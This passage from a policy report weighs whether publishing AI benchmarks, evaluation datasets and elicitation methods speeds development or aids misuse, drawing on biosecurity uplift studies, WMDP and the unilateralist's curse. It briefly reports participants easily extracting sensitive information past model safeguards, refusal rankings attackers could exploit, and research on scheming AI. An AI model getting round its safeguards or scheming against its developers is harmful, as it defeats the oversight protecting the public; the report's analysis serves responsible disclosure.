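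### Tests as training material

The best evidence that measurement can speed up AI development is about tests. Donoho credits public challenges with much of the progress in deep learning. Ngo says that researchers at AI companies have described a shortage of good evaluations as a bottleneck.

The link is even closer for agents, because a training environment has the same parts as an automatically graded test. Mechanize, which sells such environments to leading AI developers, explains that a model must complete a task such as debugging an application, and its grade then serves as the reward in training. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes another company whose environments both train and test agents. Publishing a large set of realistic tasks with the grading software therefore gives developers material they would otherwise have to build or buy.

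Contamination is weaker evidence of acceleration. A model that memorises a fix from SWE-bench Verified scores higher without becoming a better programmer. Anyone claiming that the benchmark sped up development would have to show that models also improved at similar problems they had never seen.

Developers can now buy private environments from several suppliers, so publishing one more test would probably speed up AI development less than it would have a decade ago. Publishing a test of a skill that nobody else has worked out how to grade could still speed it up a great deal.

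An estimate of the compute behind a released model gives developers little to train on, though they may learn from it how much a rival has spent. A score shows them where a model is weak, and a large collection of automatically graded tasks lets them work on that weakness directly. The task collection is therefore the release most likely to speed up development, and the one that needs the most thought from producers.

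### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left their jobs at Epoch AI to found Mechanize. All three had worked on the correction to the Chinchilla results. They announced that they would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to make possible "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible. They said the potential market was enormous because American workers earn about $18 trillion a year in total.

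Dyos (2025) reported the backlash in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Ngo found it jarring that people who had worked on evaluations as a public good were now using that work to speed up AI. Anthony Aguirre said he had great respect for the founders' work at Epoch AI, but he expected automating most human labour to be a huge loss for most people and to contribute to disaster.

Others thought the founders had not betrayed anyone. Tao Lin, who had talked with them over several years, said they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to acceleration. Besiroglu told Ngo that the founders were not part of the AI safety community. Ngo replied that his criticism still applied because they had benefited enough from the community, but conceded that they were a less central example than he had first suggested.

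Epoch AI publicly wished the founders well, which one critic took as a tacit endorsement. Sevilla responded to the wider criticism that his staff held a range of views and that people could use Epoch AI's work whatever they believed. *AI 2027*, for example, relied heavily on Epoch AI's data, though he disagreed with the scenario's outlook.

Another dispute was over what kind of AI the company would help build. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the venture as a step towards specialised AI, which he considered safer than a race to general superintelligence. Ngo replied that working with others and completing long tasks without clear criteria for success were among the least specialised skills he had ever heard a company propose to develop.

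thezvi traced much of the disagreement to timing. The founders did not expect superintelligence until about 2045, even with efforts like theirs. If they are right, automating ordinary jobs could bring people benefits long before the greatest dangers arrive. If superintelligence is much closer, the company's work leaves less time to prepare for it. thezvi had also stopped worrying about extra money flowing into AI and was more concerned about which abilities developers were trying to improve.

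The founders left with expertise they would have had even if Epoch AI had kept its data private. Some critics suspected that the founders' company would draw on evaluations built at Epoch AI, but they offered no evidence that it had. Other startups sell similar environments, so developers would probably have found suppliers without this one.

The episode is therefore weak evidence that publishing compute estimates or benchmark scores speeds up AI development. It is stronger evidence that people who know how to test AI at a job also know much of what is needed to train it for that job. A funder worried about acceleration should ask what skills people will gain from a measurement project, as well as what it will publish.

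### How researchers could measure the effect

A study could compare skills that have public benchmarks with similar skills that researchers measure only in private. Suppose models had been gaining 5 points every six months in two such skills. If they gained 11 points in one skill in the six months after a benchmark for it was published, and 7 in the other, publication might account for 4 of the 11. The scores would have to come from held-out questions, because training on published questions can raise scores without improving the skill.

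The comparison could still mislead, because researchers tend to build benchmarks for skills that developers already want to improve. An institute could deal with this by choosing at random which benchmarks to publish. If it had ten ready, it could publish five, hold back the other five for a year, and run all ten on new models in the meantime. Ten benchmarks would give only a rough answer, and the public would have to wait for five of them, but the result would be better than any evidence now available.

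The effect on investment would be harder to isolate because evaluators often publish scores within days of a model's release, and the release itself attracts money. Developers' internal records would help more, especially if they showed that a company had changed its budget or training plans after reading an outside measurement. Companies could give those records to a regulator or an independent researcher without making them public.

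Researchers might get a rough idea of *c* from history, if they could find technologies that attracted money early and check whether their progress later slowed. They could not determine *w* this way, because the value of an extra day later depends on whether governments and developers would use it to make AI safer.

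## Finding the parts of a measurement that could help someone cause harm

Publishing a measurement can also help someone misuse AI. An evaluation can contain a harmless score and a dangerous appendix, so its producer needs to examine each part separately.

### The hazardous parts of an evaluation

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists four kinds of information that could spread dangerous abilities if evaluators shared them.

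Results can reveal that AI has made a new kind of attack possible, and a government or criminal group might then invest in it. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the nuclear bomb in the 1940s, when simply knowing that such a weapon could be built was worth more than any other secret about it. The hazard depends on the result being a surprise, so announcing that another model has an ability reveals very little if several public models already have it.

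Test datasets can be hazardous because models can learn dangerous skills from graded tasks. For example, a large set of expert questions and answers about a harmful subject could teach a model the ability that the testers wanted to detect.

Elicitation techniques could help a wrongdoer who has a similar model and copies the evaluators' steps. Shevlane and colleagues advise particular caution if a technique took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop, since a wrongdoer would struggle to reinvent it.

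The last item is trained models. Researchers sometimes make a model dangerous on purpose to study it, and anyone who obtained a copy would have the dangerous ability itself. The risk is greater when making the model required original research than when it followed a standard recipe. Shevlane and colleagues compare such original research to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new properties, and suggest that it may need very high security.

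They call these potential hazards and do not estimate how often anyone has exploited them, or say how an evaluator should decide whether a result or technique is too dangerous to share. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, found the same gap in Conjecture's infohazard policy, which leaves a coordinator to decide how secret each piece of information should be but does not say what the decision should depend on.

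### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) propose assessing a publication by comparing how much it helps people misuse a technology with how much it helps others prevent misuse. They deliberately leave out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and public oversight, so a publication could harm security slightly and still be worthwhile.

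The first factor on the attackers' side is how much they would know anyway, since they could discover the information themselves or learn it from one another. Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument because if every group relied on it, everyone would publish. Instead, they ask researchers to choose the rule they would want the whole field to follow. That makes sense where a field can agree on a rule, but it is less convincing for a lone institute that knows a rival will publish next week, because withholding would delay the information by only a few days.

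The second factor is whether attackers could use the information. They would have to come across it, understand it, and have whatever else the attack requires. Defensive knowledge can also help them. For example, knowing how a detection system works may let someone design an attack that avoids it.

Together, these factors mean that publication matters most to people of moderate ability. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a piece of research. Ten could work it out alone, 90 could use it only after reading about it, and 900 could not use it even then. Publication helps only the 90, who are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". If the researchers also released an easy-to-use tool, perhaps 400 of the 900 could use that, and publication would help 490 people.

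The form of a release affects which attackers it helps. A new scientific insight mainly helps skilled attackers who could not quite have reached it on their own. Code helps less skilled attackers, and a model's weights help those who could not afford to train the model.

The same two factors apply to defenders. A publication might give them a useful idea or alert them to a danger, but an alert is worth little if they already know. Shevlane and Dafoe then add three more factors:

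- How many additional people will work on a solution?
- Does an effective solution exist? The weakness may be superficial or fundamental, defenders may or may not be able to detect the attack, and some attacks would overwhelm any defence.
- How hard is the solution to spread? One company can change its own website, but other solutions require millions of people to act.

The more damage a flaw could cause, the more harm or good publishing it can do, depending on whether publication mainly helps attackers or defenders. A flaw in Facebook matters more than the same flaw in a small website.

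### Why software habits may not carry over

In computer security, this balance often favours publication. Once researchers privately warn a software company about a flaw, the company can usually write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely and reaches many users through automatic updates. Attackers also had a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so publishing it later helps them little.

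AI researchers borrowed this reasoning in the dispute over GPT-2. One of the Brown University students who copied the model pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by about a month, far less than OpenAI did. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, defended his team's immediate release of its own model by comparing it to information security research, where people need access to dangerous tools to build defences.

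Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the comparison with software security does not hold when nobody can make a fix. Some viruses, including HIV, still have no vaccine despite many attempts to make one. Publishing details of such a virus might help an attacker, but it could not speed up a vaccine that nobody knows how to make. Even a successful vaccine takes much longer to reach people than a software update.

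Persuasion and impersonation exploit habits that people need. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited the way people recognise one another by voice. A general warning might stop some frauds, but it would also make people doubt genuine calls.

Software that detects AI-generated material could help, but it has limits. In research on the text generator GROVER, removing the articles that a detector caught left ones that were harder to detect. Checking telephone calls might require monitoring private conversations, and the software would sometimes flag innocent callers.

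Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They were mainly discussing research that creates an ability. A score gives attackers almost nothing they can use and may alert defenders to a danger they had missed, so Shevlane and Dafoe's conclusion is more relevant to test datasets and elicitation techniques than to scores.

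### What AI help changes for novices

An attacker's ability to use a piece of information now depends partly on how much AI could help. Two studies from February 2026 tested this with people who had little experience in laboratory biology.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult problems to solve on a computer. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading AI models. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts working without AI on four of the tests, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three.

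The study was small. Ten people without a science background took the written tests, and 47 with a technical background typically did one longer task each. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

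*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether help from AI models carries over to a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with both the internet and AI models whose safety filters were off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that represent the work of making a virus.

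Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) finished the three central tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI was least useful when it had to recommend exact materials, because it often got them wrong. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

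The two studies are consistent if AI helps people more with knowing what to do than with doing it. A producer can therefore no longer assume that technical language will keep a novice from understanding a document. Lack of practical skill still seemed to be a barrier in 2025, but we can infer little about newer models from the trial.

### Questions to ask about each part

A producer can turn the framework into a list of questions. The early ones are easier to answer and may settle the matter.

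1. What harmful act could this part help with, and how?
2. Could the people who might attempt it already get the same information?
3. Could they use it with an AI model to help them, and what else would they need?
4. Would defenders learn something they do not already know?
5. Does a defence exist, and could it spread before an attacker acts?
6. How bad would the harm be if these answers were wrong?
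7. Would a less detailed version give defenders most of the benefit?

If nobody can describe a plausible way the measurement could help someone cause harm, the producer can publish it. Withholding information achieves little if attackers could easily find it elsewhere.

Suppose an institute tests a new model on 200 questions about biology laboratory problems. The model answers 40 percent correctly with ordinary prompts and 60 percent after the testers develop a better elicitation method. Human specialists average 30 percent. The institute wants to publish the overall score, one sample question and the elicitation method.

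| Question | Overall score | Sample question | Elicitation method |
|---|---|---|---|
| How could it help an attacker? | It shows that the model is worth trying | It might contain a useful detail | It could make a similar model more capable |
| Could attackers already get it? | Roughly, from other models' scores | It depends on the subject | Probably not, if the testers invented it |
| Could they use it? | Not directly | Only slightly | Yes, if they have a similar model |
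| What would defenders learn? | How urgently to act | What the score means | How to test and protect other models |
| Could a defence spread in time? | The developer can strengthen its safeguards | The testers can remove the detail first | Only where the developer still controls the model |
| How bad could a mistake be? | Probably minor | Minor, once the detail is gone | Potentially severe |
| Would less detail do? | No, the score is already a summary | Yes | Yes, for most readers |
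| Decision | Publish | Publish an edited version | Publish a summary and restrict the rest |

Regulators and attackers can both learn from the score that the model outperforms specialists on this kind of problem, but a percentage does not help with any step of an attack. Publishing the score could help attackers if the model had public weights and few safeguards, because naming the model would show them which one to download.

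Without a sample question, readers cannot tell whether the model recalled textbook facts or solved practical problems. The institute could choose a question on a harmless subject or remove the name of the organism. One question out of 200 is also of little use for training a model, whereas 150 would be useful.

The elicitation method is the hardest of the three to decide on because honest testers and attackers can use the same instructions. Readers need to know that elicitation raised the score from 40 to 60 percent, or they may underestimate models that nobody has tested as thoroughly. The institute can publish both scores, the hours its staff spent and the general approach. If the method was to ask the model to reason step by step, there is no reason to hide it because it is common knowledge. If it was a specially built training set, the institute should share it only with the developer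 and a few trusted testers.

AI developers have reached similar conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which draws on discussions among the industry group's member companies, recommends publishing the main findings and an example question without its hazardous details. It recommends sharing most information about elicitation only within trusted networks. Many of the experts consulted wanted elicitation methods to be public, but the group could not reach a consensus.

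### How two test-makers decided

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The version in the paper had 4,157 multiple-choice questions. They published it because developers kept their own tests private, which left other researchers without a good way to measure dangerous knowledge or develop methods for removing it from models.

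The questions cover subjects that lead up to the most dangerous knowledge, resemble it, or form one component of it, but do not ask for it directly. Li and colleagues expected that a model without this related knowledge would probably lack the most dangerous knowledge too.

Specialists then flagged any questions they considered sensitive, and the team removed those immediately. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more specialists checked every question in those subjects. Lawyers also helped the team check that publication complied with US export controls.

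The public test was soon useful for defence. Li and colleagues used it to evaluate a method of "unlearning", which removes knowledge from a trained model. One model's score on the biology questions fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. Researchers still use WMDP to evaluate unlearning, although *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts only about 3,670 questions in it.

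WMDP is less useful for judging how dangerous a model is. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, thought many of its questions resembled a science quiz and noted that leading models were already close to the top score. Li and colleagues themselves warned that a high-scoring model might still be unable to combine its knowledge into a plan.

The team was more careful with the biology papers it used for unlearning. People could already find each paper on PubMed, the database of biomedical literature it came from, but SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that helped build WMDP, shares the collection only on request, and recipients may not pass it on without permission. The application form gives no reason, but a ready-made collection could be an attention hazard because an attacker wouldn't have to search for the papers.

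SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test measures more practical knowledge. Its questions are about why a laboratory procedure has gone wrong, often include an image, and are meant to have answers that are not online. Ho and Berg report that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. According to Zhang and colleagues, the best model in the original study outperformed 94 percent of the virologists. Chow reported in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that experts saw this ability as a help in preventing disease and a potential aid to people seeking biological weapons.

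The test's makers excluded explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by the model's developer. They also appear to have restricted access to the questions, since Zhang and colleagues identify only two tests in their study as publicly released, and this is not one of them. SecureBio withholds the answers to its private tests from developers and reports only overall scores, so that nobody can train a model to do better on particular tasks. It also keeps some tasks entirely to itself and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest.

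The framework helps explain why the two tests have different rules. Much of what WMDP covers is already publicly available, and researchers needed the questions to develop a defence. The virology questions are valuable because they capture knowledge that people cannot easily look up, so releasing them would give new knowledge to an attacker or a model in training.

Developers can still publish scores when the questions are restricted. Beam's developer reported 61 percent on another SecureBio test, which covers human pathogens, and noted that 31 percent is above the median for expert biologists. It also warned that its virology result covers only the 107 of 279 questions that do not need images.

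Published results can include how often a model refuses to answer, as well as its ability. SecureBio has reported that Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions on two of its tests. Regulators can use refusal rates to see whose safeguards are working, but an attacker could use a full ranking to find the models that refuse least.

### Two opposite mistakes

One mistake is to withhold information that attackers already have or could not use. Ho and Berg give the example of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which does not state the maximum score on a test of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 percent, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, which would be 125 percent. If the maximum was 100 percent, nobody could reach the threshold.

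Ho and Berg accept that developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, but they found that reports also omitted details that would not have helped anyone make a weapon, such as who had tried to make the model misbehave. Readers then have to trust a company that may have an incentive to understate the danger, since a worse result could require costly safeguards.

The opposite mistake is to assume that what is obvious to a specialist is obvious to everyone. Specialists are like the ten people in the earlier example who could work out the research alone, but publication matters most to the 90 who could not. Specialists may also forget how long it took them to learn which published methods work.

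More reviewers can help, as they did with WMDP. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 30 percent of hazardous questions, and the team removes any question that at least one of them flags. If their mistakes are independent, about 3 percent of the hazardous questions remain (0.3³). But if each reviewer wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless questions, the team loses about 14 percent of those. Reviewers with the same training also tend to miss the same hazardous questions, so the true share remaining would probably be higher than 3 percent.

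A practical check for both mistakes is to ask a trusted person from a neighbouring field to look for the information, without telling them the answer. They could spend an afternoon on it, using a search engine and an AI model that keeps no record of the conversation. If they find it in ten minutes, withholding it protects nobody, but if they still haven't found it by the end of the day, it was less obvious than the specialist thought.

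## Who decides whether to withhold

Careful people can work through the same questions about a measurement and still disagree about whether to publish it. The outcome then depends on who can release it and who can stop them. If anyone who holds a harmful result can publish it alone, it will probably come out, but giving everyone a veto would probably keep useful results hidden.

### The unilateralist's curse

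Suppose ten institutes have each discovered the same elicitation method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Every institute wants what is best for the public, but each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be beneficial. The method stays secret only if all ten judge correctly, and the chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. So there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them publishes. For *n* groups that each make the mistake with probability *p*, independently of one another, the formula is:

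chance of release = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When many people can each take an action alone, the person who most overestimates its value tends to take it. This can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

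In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, meaning the action is somewhat harmful. Each person then has about a 16 percent chance of thinking it is good. With four people, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 50 percent. If the true value is −2, that chance falls to about 9 percent, because each person is less likely to mistake a more harmful action for a good one.

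The curse therefore matters most for moderately harmful information that many people hold. Dozens of groups could work out a model's training compute from public documents, but very few people could have published what METR saw inside Anthropic.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example from the late 1970s, when only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked. All four kept the secret, but the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that secrecy let a small security elite control nuclear policy, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim to know whether the magazine was wrong to publish.

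### Ways to lift the curse

The simplest remedy is for everyone who holds the information to compare evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But they may not know who the others are, and discussing a hazardous result may spread the hazard. People can also agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do.

A person who cannot consult the others can still consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour of publishing. If everyone else has seen similar evidence and decided against it, that person has probably overestimated the benefits. Sensible bidders at auctions reason the same way, so they offer less than they think the item is worth.

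Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much caution this requires in a simple case, where the true values of actions also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, they should do so whenever their estimate is above 0. If two people can act, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1.

With four people and a true value of −1, raising the threshold for acting to 1 cuts the chance that someone acts from about 50 percent to 9 percent. If the true value is +1, the chance falls only from nearly 100 percent to 94 percent. The higher threshold prevents many mistakes and blocks few good actions, but it is hard to apply to a real dataset because nobody can express the value of publishing one so precisely.

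Under the last remedy, people keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group. Almost any fixed rule would help. Even letting the tallest person decide would work fairly well, because that person is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues suggest following existing laws and customs where these prevent people from acting alone, or holding a majority vote. People who cannot communicate can try to guess the result of such a vote.

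They leave open who should vote. If only those able to release a hazardous test set could vote, a researcher who had decided that building one was too dangerous would have no say, and neither would the people an attacker might harm. One could also argue for excluding anyone who intends to publish however the vote goes, since they would influence the others' decisions without giving up any of their own freedom.

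### When anyone can say no

The same arithmetic produces the opposite failure when any member of a group can spoil a plan. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this form of the curse with the Norse myth of Baldr, a god who could return from the dead if everything in the world wept for him, but who stayed dead because one giantess refused.

*The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) applies the curse to censorship. A reviewer who can block a post alone may be the one person who has badly underestimated its value, just as an author who publishes against everyone else's advice may be the one person who has badly overestimated it.

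The table compares several voting rules for the ten institutes. Each institute has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a result, whether the result is harmful or useful, and their mistakes are independent.

| Institutes that must approve | Chance that a harmful result comes out | Chance that a useful result stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 65 percent | Almost zero |
| 3 of 10 | 7 percent | Almost zero |
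| 6 of 10 | 0.01 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 8 of 10 | Almost zero | 7 percent |
| 10 of 10 | Almost zero | 65 percent |

A majority vote does well on both counts, but only because the institutes judge independently and make different mistakes. If all ten relied on the same adviser, they would all be right or wrong together, and every figure in the table would be 10 percent.

Requiring eight approvals to publish would make sense if a mistaken release could kill many people and a mistaken delay would only inconvenience researchers. Three might be reasonable for an ordinary benchmark score.

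### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history may not support their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among those officials.

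The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes this objection further. People who defy a group already risk losing friends, funding and promotion, and sometimes their freedom. The essay argues that a general rule of conformity would add to these pressures and slow progress, and that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to a specific harm. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the pressure to conform has weakened in science, where researchers now win prizes for being original and first.

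The curse also assumes that everyone is trying to serve the common good. Suppose a company's staff know that its model failed a safety test, and all but one of them want to keep the result private. Most of them would lose money if the news hurt the company, so their agreement is weak evidence that silence is best for the public. The dissenter would have much more reason to worry about the curse if the others were independent researchers with nothing to gain from silence.

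Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but thought institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch them. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and considered future AI an example of all three.

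Nobody can recall a hazardous AI test set once people have downloaded it, which makes it less like the malaria drug. The producer's review before publication may be the only one, so how producers carry it out matters.

### How Epoch AI decides

In 2022, someone asked Epoch AI on an online forum how it decided what to study and publish, out of concern that its work might encourage people to build larger models. Epoch AI replied that its staff announced plans to publish a paper or blog post, and any of them could object. They then discussed the objection and withheld the work if they concluded the harm outweighed the benefits. If they could not agree, they asked trusted partners for advice. They shared some unpublished work privately, case by case.

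This procedure avoids giving every employee a veto, because an objection only starts a discussion. Outside advisers can also catch a mistake that the whole staff shares. But Epoch AI chose those advisers itself, and the policy did not specify what would happen if they also disagreed.

The person who replied for Epoch AI remembered three in-depth discussions about particular publications, but none of the discussions led to a substantive change. In at least three cases, staff also dropped a project or removed information from an article, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to a topic (an attention hazard). Staff seem to have dealt with these concerns before anyone needed to make a formal objection.

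That record could mean that staff noticed problems early, or that people who had chosen to work at an open-data institute rarely thought its work was dangerous enough to stop. Six or so cases are too few to tell, and outsiders cannot judge the decisions without knowing what Epoch AI withheld. One participant in the discussion thought it was unwise even to ask about secret projects, because an organisation that had one might need to lie, but later decided that this was overthinking.

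Epoch AI described its general approach again in June 2025 but did not repeat the procedure, so it is unclear whether the 2022 version still applies. Epoch AI now takes no position on whether advancing AI is good for society, and is willing to take on projects that speed up or slow down AI if their main purpose is to improve public understanding. A staff member who objected to a paper only because it might speed up AI would probably find it harder to win the argument now.

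At the time, Epoch AI was also considering whether to test models for developers before release. It worried that confidentiality agreements would prevent it from sharing what it learned. Under such an agreement, the developer could block publication regardless of what Epoch AI's staff and advisers thought.

Apollo Research, an evaluation group that one of Epoch AI's co-founders left to start, studies scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets the opposite default on privacy. Every new project begins at the highest level, and anyone who wants to make it more open has to justify the change.

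The default matters most when staff are busy or unsure. Epoch AI publishes work unless someone raises a concern, while Apollo Research keeps it private until someone makes the case for sharing it. Apollo Research's rule is safer for records of a model's dangerous behaviour, but it would be a poor fit for a database of chip sales, because most entries are harmless and users need regular updates.

### Cotra's survey

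An institute can also consult outsiders before starting a project. Ajeya Cotra did this in 2023, when she was at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and wanted to fund better measurements of what language models could do in the real world. She expected this to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits of better understanding would outweigh the harm. To check that she was not falling for the unilateralist's curse, she surveyed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

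Thirty of them replied. Eleven thought the funding would be positive, 14 leaned that way, four had no idea, and one leaned negative. Nobody chose the most negative answer. Respondents were less comfortable than these answers suggest, since 11 of the 30 described their first instinct as torn. Twenty-five considered their views their own, rating their independence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The 17 people who did not reply could not have reversed the result. Even if all of them and the four undecided people had been opposed, there would have been 25 in favour and 22 against.

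Cotra's choice of whom to ask is a more serious problem, because everyone she asked already worked on AI risk. She tried to include academics, policy specialists, company staff and different schools of thought, and she invited respondents to suggest groups she had missed. Still, nobody can calculate how many opponents a different list would have included.

One critic argued that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, she had selected the respondents, and she began her email by telling them she wanted to launch the programme. The replies were not anonymous, so someone who hoped for a grant might have hesitated to tell her that her plan was harmful.

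This kind of pressure could matter in the worst case. If four of the 25 supporters and all 17 people who did not reply were secretly opposed, the result would have been 21 in favour and 22 against. That combination is unlikely, but an anonymous survey would have made it easier to rule out.

Some respondents also attached conditions. Oliver Habryka leaned in favour but thought it would be bad to spend $5 million training advanced models on a wide variety of game environments. He was more comfortable with projects that cost less than $1 million. Nate Soares was one of the four respondents who had no idea, and he doubted that anyone had a plan for acting on alarming results.

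Cotra announced the funding that November in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023). One was for tests of AI agents and the other for research on the wider effects of language models. Respondents had judged the programme before its projects existed, so their support could not show whether a particular project should later publish its test questions or elicitation methods.

### Review by conferences and other outside bodies

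Internal discussions and private surveys both leave the producer in charge. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and other groups, wanted more review from outside. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations:

- Researchers should report their contribution, their motivation, the likely consequences of their work and the compute they used.
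- They should also make discussion of those consequences a normal part of research.
- Research leaders should review risks early, when a team can still change its plans.
- They should praise people who point out risks.
- Conferences and journals should check whether authors have thought seriously about consequences.
- They should set up a separate process to decide whether a paper is too risky to publish in full.

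The last two recommendations separate judging an author's honesty from judging the danger of publishing. If reviewers rejected papers because of the risks their authors described, authors would learn to describe fewer. A separate panel with different expertise could look for a safer way to publish, such as removing some details or sharing the code only with people it had vetted.

Reporting compute also helps with risk assessment, because a reviewer can use it to estimate how many attackers could afford to copy the work.

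Partnership on AI could not require anyone to follow its advice. It warned that review could become a box-ticking exercise or give people a false sense of security, and that a published discussion of possible misuse could give attackers ideas. It also described how uncoordinated rules could clash. For example, a team might withhold its training data as too risky to release, and a conference that required open data might then reject its paper.

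Conferences have more power, since researchers need accepted papers to get jobs and grants. In 2020, NeurIPS required impact statements and rejected four papers on ethical grounds. The following year it introduced a checklist for authors covering ethics, social impact and reproducibility.

A conference can withhold only its own endorsement, and a paper it rejects may already be online as a preprint. Conference reviewers also have no control over the measurements that METR and Epoch AI publish on their own websites.

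The United States set up a government board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. It advises on legitimate biological research that someone could misuse. In 2011 it considered two papers on how H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread between mammals. Publishing the details might help scientists prepare for a pandemic but also help someone cause one.

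The board recommended removing some of the details, then reversed its position in 2012 after receiving revised manuscripts. A board should be able to change its mind when a paper changes, so the reversal does not prove that it gave in to pressure. But because the board reversed itself, nobody knows whether the scientists and journals would have followed its original advice, as Partnership on AI observed. The board is American, so a similar body for AI would need counterparts in other countries.

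Armstrong used flu research of this kind as an example of a rare but extreme risk that ordinary scientific review handles badly. When challenged by critics, the researchers relied on internal reviews, reviewers with similar priorities and general arguments for pursuing knowledge.

Voluntary restraint has worked at least once. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing. Withholding AI measurements would be harder to coordinate because nonprofits, companies and governments in many countries produce them, and some of these organizations compete.

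A single institute could act without waiting for such an agreement. It could ask five reviewers, at least two from outside, to vote anonymously on each part of an evaluation by a fixed date. It could publish scores unless four reviewers objected, and restrict test questions and elicitation methods unless four approved their release. It could also publish how often it withheld something and how the reviewers voted. Outsiders still could not judge the individual decisions, but they could see whether the reviewers ever disagreed with the institute.

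## Releasing part of a result and letting outsiders check the rest

Reviewers who vote against publishing an elicitation method still have to decide who may see it and how long everyone else must wait. They rarely need to keep the whole result secret. Under tiered disclosure, the public, a trusted circle and a few responsible parties receive different amounts of detail about the result. The public must take the withheld details on trust unless the producer gives outsiders a way to check them.

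### Three tiers for biology evaluations

The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a scheme of this kind for evaluations that test whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. The scheme sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers. For eight of the 18, the tier depends on the evaluation's results.

| Tier | Who receives the information | Usually stays in this tier | May move, depending on the result |
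|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, the field of biology, an outline of the methods, who took part, full methods and results for public benchmarks, and the study's limitations | The models tested, example tasks, how the evaluators analysed the results, and the main findings |
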